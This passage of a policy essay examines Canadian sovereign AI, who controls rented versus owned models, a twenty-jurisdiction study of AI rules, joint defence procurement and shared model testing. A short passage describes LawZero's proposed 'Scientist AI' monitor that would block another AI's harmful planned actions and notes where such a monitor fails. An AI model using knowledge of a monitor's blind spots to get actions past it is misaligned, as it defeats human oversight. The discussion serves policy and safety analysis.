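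But sensitive government work needs far less computing power than training a frontier model. If DND's tool processed 2,000 reports a day, each about 2,000 words long, it would handle around 60 *tokens* (words or pieces of words) per second on average. One modern AI server can do that. Canada could therefore run its most sensitive tools on its own machines, as long as it accepted models somewhat less capable than the best.

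### Who controls a sovereign model?

Carney announced in Montreal on 29 October that the government would invest up to $1.6 billion in Cohere, as part of a $7 billion funding round that valued the company at $35.7 billion, according to Boursorama's *IA* (2026). At that valuation, the full $1.6 billion would buy about 4.5 percent of the company. A shareholder with a stake that small does not ordinarily decide what a company sells or to whom, though Ottawa may have negotiated special rights.

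One of the other investors is Nvidia, the American company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. Canadian data centres depend on those chips, and the US government can restrict their export. If it did, chips already in Canada would keep working, but Canada might be unable to replace or add to them. Foreign companies can also control data centres located in Canada. Meta will decide who uses its Alberta data centre, and Cohere arranged to use federally subsidised computing power at an Ontario site run by CoreWeave, an American company.

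Da Mota accused the government of mistaking ownership for control. A safeguard depends on who can switch a system off, change it, read its data or refuse a particular use. Canada could own a data centre without having all of these powers, and it could have most of them over a model it rents.

*Sovereign AI*, meaning AI that a country can run and govern for itself, would make Canada less dependent on foreign suppliers, but it would also remove a supplier's ability to refuse government demands. When the Pentagon wanted Claude without restrictions, Anthropic could refuse and tell the public why. If CSIS ran a Canadian model on government servers with government engineers, nobody outside the state could refuse. A supplier's refusal is a weak safeguard, but without it the courts, NSIRA and Parliament matter more. Sovereign AI therefore needs stronger domestic oversight than rented AI does, yet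 the government has so far put much more money into building it than into overseeing it.

Canada's export plans raise the same problem abroad. Cohere assures foreign governments that no outsider can read their data or shut down their system, which is the assurance Canada wants for itself. A democracy with independent courts has good reasons to want this, but so does a government that plans to track its critics, and Canada could not switch off the model if it found out.

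### What twenty jurisdictions have in common

Canada can't build everything itself, so it could work with other countries in the same position. How far they could agree depends partly on their existing rules. The most detailed comparison of those rules is *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, a working paper that Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues published in August 2026.

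Schwab and colleagues chose places that host no frontier developer but have some influence over how people use AI, including Canada, Britain, Japan, India, Brazil, Kenya and the European Union as a whole. They put Cohere's models below their frontier threshold, which is based on estimates of the computing power used in training, although the company's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, says it builds frontier AI. They also chose countries for regional spread and for the languages their team could read, so the sample is not representative of all middle powers.

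From June to July 2026, the researchers searched laws, regulations, guidance, strategies and bills for four kinds of rules on general-purpose AI: assessments of large-scale risks, tests of models, prohibitions, and duties to report serious incidents. They recorded who had to do what, and noted when a full search found nothing. AI software helped extract much of the text, and outside experts checked the results for each jurisdiction.

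The search produced 101 documents containing 382 relevant provisions. Only 20 of the documents were binding law, and they held 22 percent of the provisions. The wording was often firmer than the legal force behind it:

| Wording of the provision | Number |
|---|---:|
| Recommendation from a body without power to enforce it | 126 |
| Recommendation from a body with enforcement powers | 55 |
| Requirement | 94 |
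| Prohibition | 64 |
| Standing task for a public body | 27 |
| Duty to report | 9 |
| Permission | 7 |

Most of the 94 requirements appeared in guidance or in bills that had not passed, rather than in binding law. Of the 136 provisions on testing, six were binding, and 90 allowed or required organisations to assess themselves. According to the abstract, only the EU legally requires developers to test their models, but according to the detailed findings, South Korea does too.

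Canada had provisions on risk assessment, testing and prohibitions but no duty to report serious incidents. Its one definition of the technology appeared in non-binding guidance and covered only generative AI.

The researchers left defence and national security out of their counts, which leaves a large gap on military AI. Rules in those areas are often secret, so a search of public documents could not distinguish a hidden rule from a missing one. On civilian surveillance, they found 12 prohibitions, at least eight of them from Article 5 of the EU's AI Act. A coalition that wanted common limits on police facial recognition could start from the European wording, but would find little binding law elsewhere.

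### Buying together

Canada has already joined one large purchasing scheme, the EU's defence procurement programme, SAFE. AM800 CKLW's *PM Carney, von der Leyen float ‘associate member’ status at Canada-EU summit* (2026) describes Canada as the programme's only non-European partner. SAFE offers EU members up to €150 billion in loans for weapons and equipment. Canada can't borrow the money, but it can take part in joint purchases, and its companies can compete for more of the work.

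The EU regulation behind SAFE generally limits parts from outside the participating countries to 35 percent of a product's cost. For more complex equipment, including AI and larger drones, the contractor must also be able to change the design without an outside government's permission and replace any component under foreign restrictions. This *design authority* rule addresses control more directly than an ownership rule would.

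A drone maker that built its navigation software on an American model would have trouble meeting that rule if the licence forbade changes or the US government could block them. It might have to switch to a model it could modify and keep. The buyer would then be much less exposed to a cut-off like the one in June. But SAFE's design rule does not restrict what soldiers do with the drone, and a country could still use equipment it fully controlled to attack civilians.

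Joint purchases could also carry other conditions. According to Schwab and colleagues, Japan's 2026 guideline on government purchases of generative AI requires suppliers to complete check sheets on testing, with a check before release and another after any major update. It binds only companies that sell to the Japanese government, and it needs no new statute. If Canada, Japan and several European countries used the same check sheet, a supplier could prepare one set of evidence for all of them and would lose several customers by refusing.

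Forethought, a research organisation, argues that middle powers should insist on the same commercial terms for frontier AI as American companies get. That would help if a developer sold its best model only to Americans or charged foreigners more. It would not have helped in June, because American customers lost access too. Common terms would have to cover cut-offs, including how long the supplier keeps an older version running and whether buyers can hold their own copy.

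### Testing together

The Canadian AI Safety Institute is the obvious body to test models with allies. According to Schwab and colleagues, the government recently renamed it the Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science institute, and it belongs to an international network of similar bodies. A Canadian expert told them that one organisation runs academic research while another does work directed by the government. The expert also said the National Research Council had recently advertised for someone to evaluate frontier models, so the testing capacity is still quite new.

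Canada's institute cannot make a company hand over a model or fix a fault. Neither can Britain's larger institute, which tests only what developers choose to submit. Of the eleven jurisdictions in the study with a testing body, only the EU has one that can act on its findings. Canada could give its institute more influence without giving it enforcement powers, by barring federal departments from buying any high-risk model the institute had not examined.

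Countries could each do less testing by sharing the work. Six of them could split the 1,500 hours of checking needed to show an error rate below 0.1 percent, at 250 hours each. They could share tests for common faults, such as made-up sources or leaked data, but each would still have to test on its own material, because a model that passes on German police files may fail on intercepted calls in Punjabi.

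LawZero, a Montreal non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, could eventually contribute a technical safeguard, which the institutes do not. It is developing "Scientist AI", a system meant to predict and explain rather than pursue goals of its own. One proposed use is to estimate whether another AI's planned action would cause harm and block the action if the risk is too high. In September, Canada announced an investment of $150 million in LawZero, and Germany announced one of €100 million.

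Such a monitor would appeal to military or police buyers because it would not come from the company selling the model. But it is still a research project, and harm is hardest to estimate where context matters most. A monitor might easily recognise an instruction to delete a hospital's records, but it couldn't tell from map coordinates alone whether a building was a barracks or a school.

### The case against middle-power governance

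In the January 2026 essay *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht argues that much of this effort is misdirected because countries without frontier developers cannot control how American companies build their models. He points to the EU's AI Act, which is unpopular and has been repeatedly delayed. He writes that if a rule became a real burden, a developer could ask the US government to help it avoid complying.

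He adds that such rules worked best when few politicians were paying attention. The EU's data protection law spread partly because officials had time to build it up before it met much resistance. AI is now too prominent for that. Trying anyway could also hurt the cause of AI safety, because Americans may come to see it as a foreign attempt to regulate their economy, and middle-power governments may stop listening to people who ask them to sacrifice national interests for a global mission.

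Leicht would rather have these countries defend themselves against misuse of AI and protect their economies. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that middle powers can compete and even lead in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

Leicht's scepticism is persuasive about how companies train models, and the June episode supports it. The US government stopped and restarted a product used around the world, and no ally had a formal role in either decision. But most of the safeguards Canada could adopt on its own concern how its armed forces, police and intelligence agencies use AI. Canada could require a warrant for bulk analysis, for example, without any leverage over AI companies in California. Leicht himself wants middle powers to concentrate on how countries deploy the technology.

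His alternative also has a weakness, because a government that adopted AI quickly to defend itself would give its security agencies more powerful tools, and he says little about how to limit them.

In his speech at Davos in January 2026, Carney took a similar view of the world, arguing that the old international order had ruptured, but he concluded that middle powers must act together or let the great powers set the terms. He favoured "variable geometry", meaning different coalitions for different issues. On AI, he said Canada would work with like-minded democracies so that it would not have to choose between dominant states and giant cloud companies.

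The Sovereign Technology Alliance with Germany followed a month later. The Government of Canada briefing note *International Engagement on Artificial Intelligence* describes the alliance's aim as reducing strategic dependence on others' technology. At the October summit, the EU also agreed to give Canadian researchers access to its supercomputers.

Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, defends a version of this approach, arguing that middle powers gain more from small, trusted partnerships built on complementary strengths than from pursuing an independence they can't achieve. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance*, a February 2026 paper from the British think tank Chatham House, puts more weight on national strategies for sovereign AI. Countries can combine the two approaches if each builds something the others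 need.

Coalitions do not automatically protect rights. At the same summit, the EU agreed that its border agency would exchange information with Canada's through the European Border Surveillance System to fight smuggling, trafficking and identity fraud. These aims are legitimate, but the agreement also gives Canadian officials more data to analyse, and nobody has announced shared limits on using AI to analyse it.

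### Retaliation, free-riding and different threats

The United States has recently put economic pressure on Canada over technology policy. On 27 June 2025, President Trump broke off trade talks because of a Canadian tax on large digital companies, most of them American. Two days later, Canada dropped the tax. That August, Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or regulations he thought discriminated against American companies.

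Some safeguards would not provoke retaliation. Limiting how the RCMP uses location data would barely affect American AI developers. Mandatory tests for models sold to the Canadian government would annoy some of them, though the US government demands early access to models for its own tests. A Canadian law that barred developers from releasing a model until Canadian officials approved it would be the most likely to provoke retaliation.

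Acting with other governments makes it harder for the United States to single out Canada, but only if the others keep to the agreement. If seven governments agreed not to buy a model without audit rights, the first to break the agreement would get the model, perhaps at a better price. OpenAI did much the same as a seller when it accepted the Pentagon's terms within hours of Anthropic's blacklisting. The United States could also offer early access as a reward to a government that broke the agreement. In June it approved Mythos 5 in stages, with American organisations ahead of foreign partners, which shows that it can decide who gets a restricted model and when.

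Testing has a milder form of this problem, since a country that pays nothing can still read the published results. The partners could publish a summary and share the test cases, detailed failures and engineers' time only with contributors. They would have to make an exception for faults that put lives at risk.

Differences over threats may be harder to manage. Poland and the Baltic states, which have left the landmine treaty because they fear Russia, would probably accept more risk from autonomous drones than Canada would. Japan and South Korea worry more about China and North Korea. Leicht argues in *The Awareness Gap* that middle powers also underestimate how fast AI is improving, so some may not see why they should pay for joint tests. Even friendly governments disagree about how close their ties should be, and Germany and some other EU members have resisted calling Canada an "associate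 member" of the bloc.

These countries are therefore more likely to agree on a common test or checklist than on rules for when a drone may fire. Polish and Canadian officers could want very different weapons and still both want to know how often the software mistakes a bus for a troop carrier.
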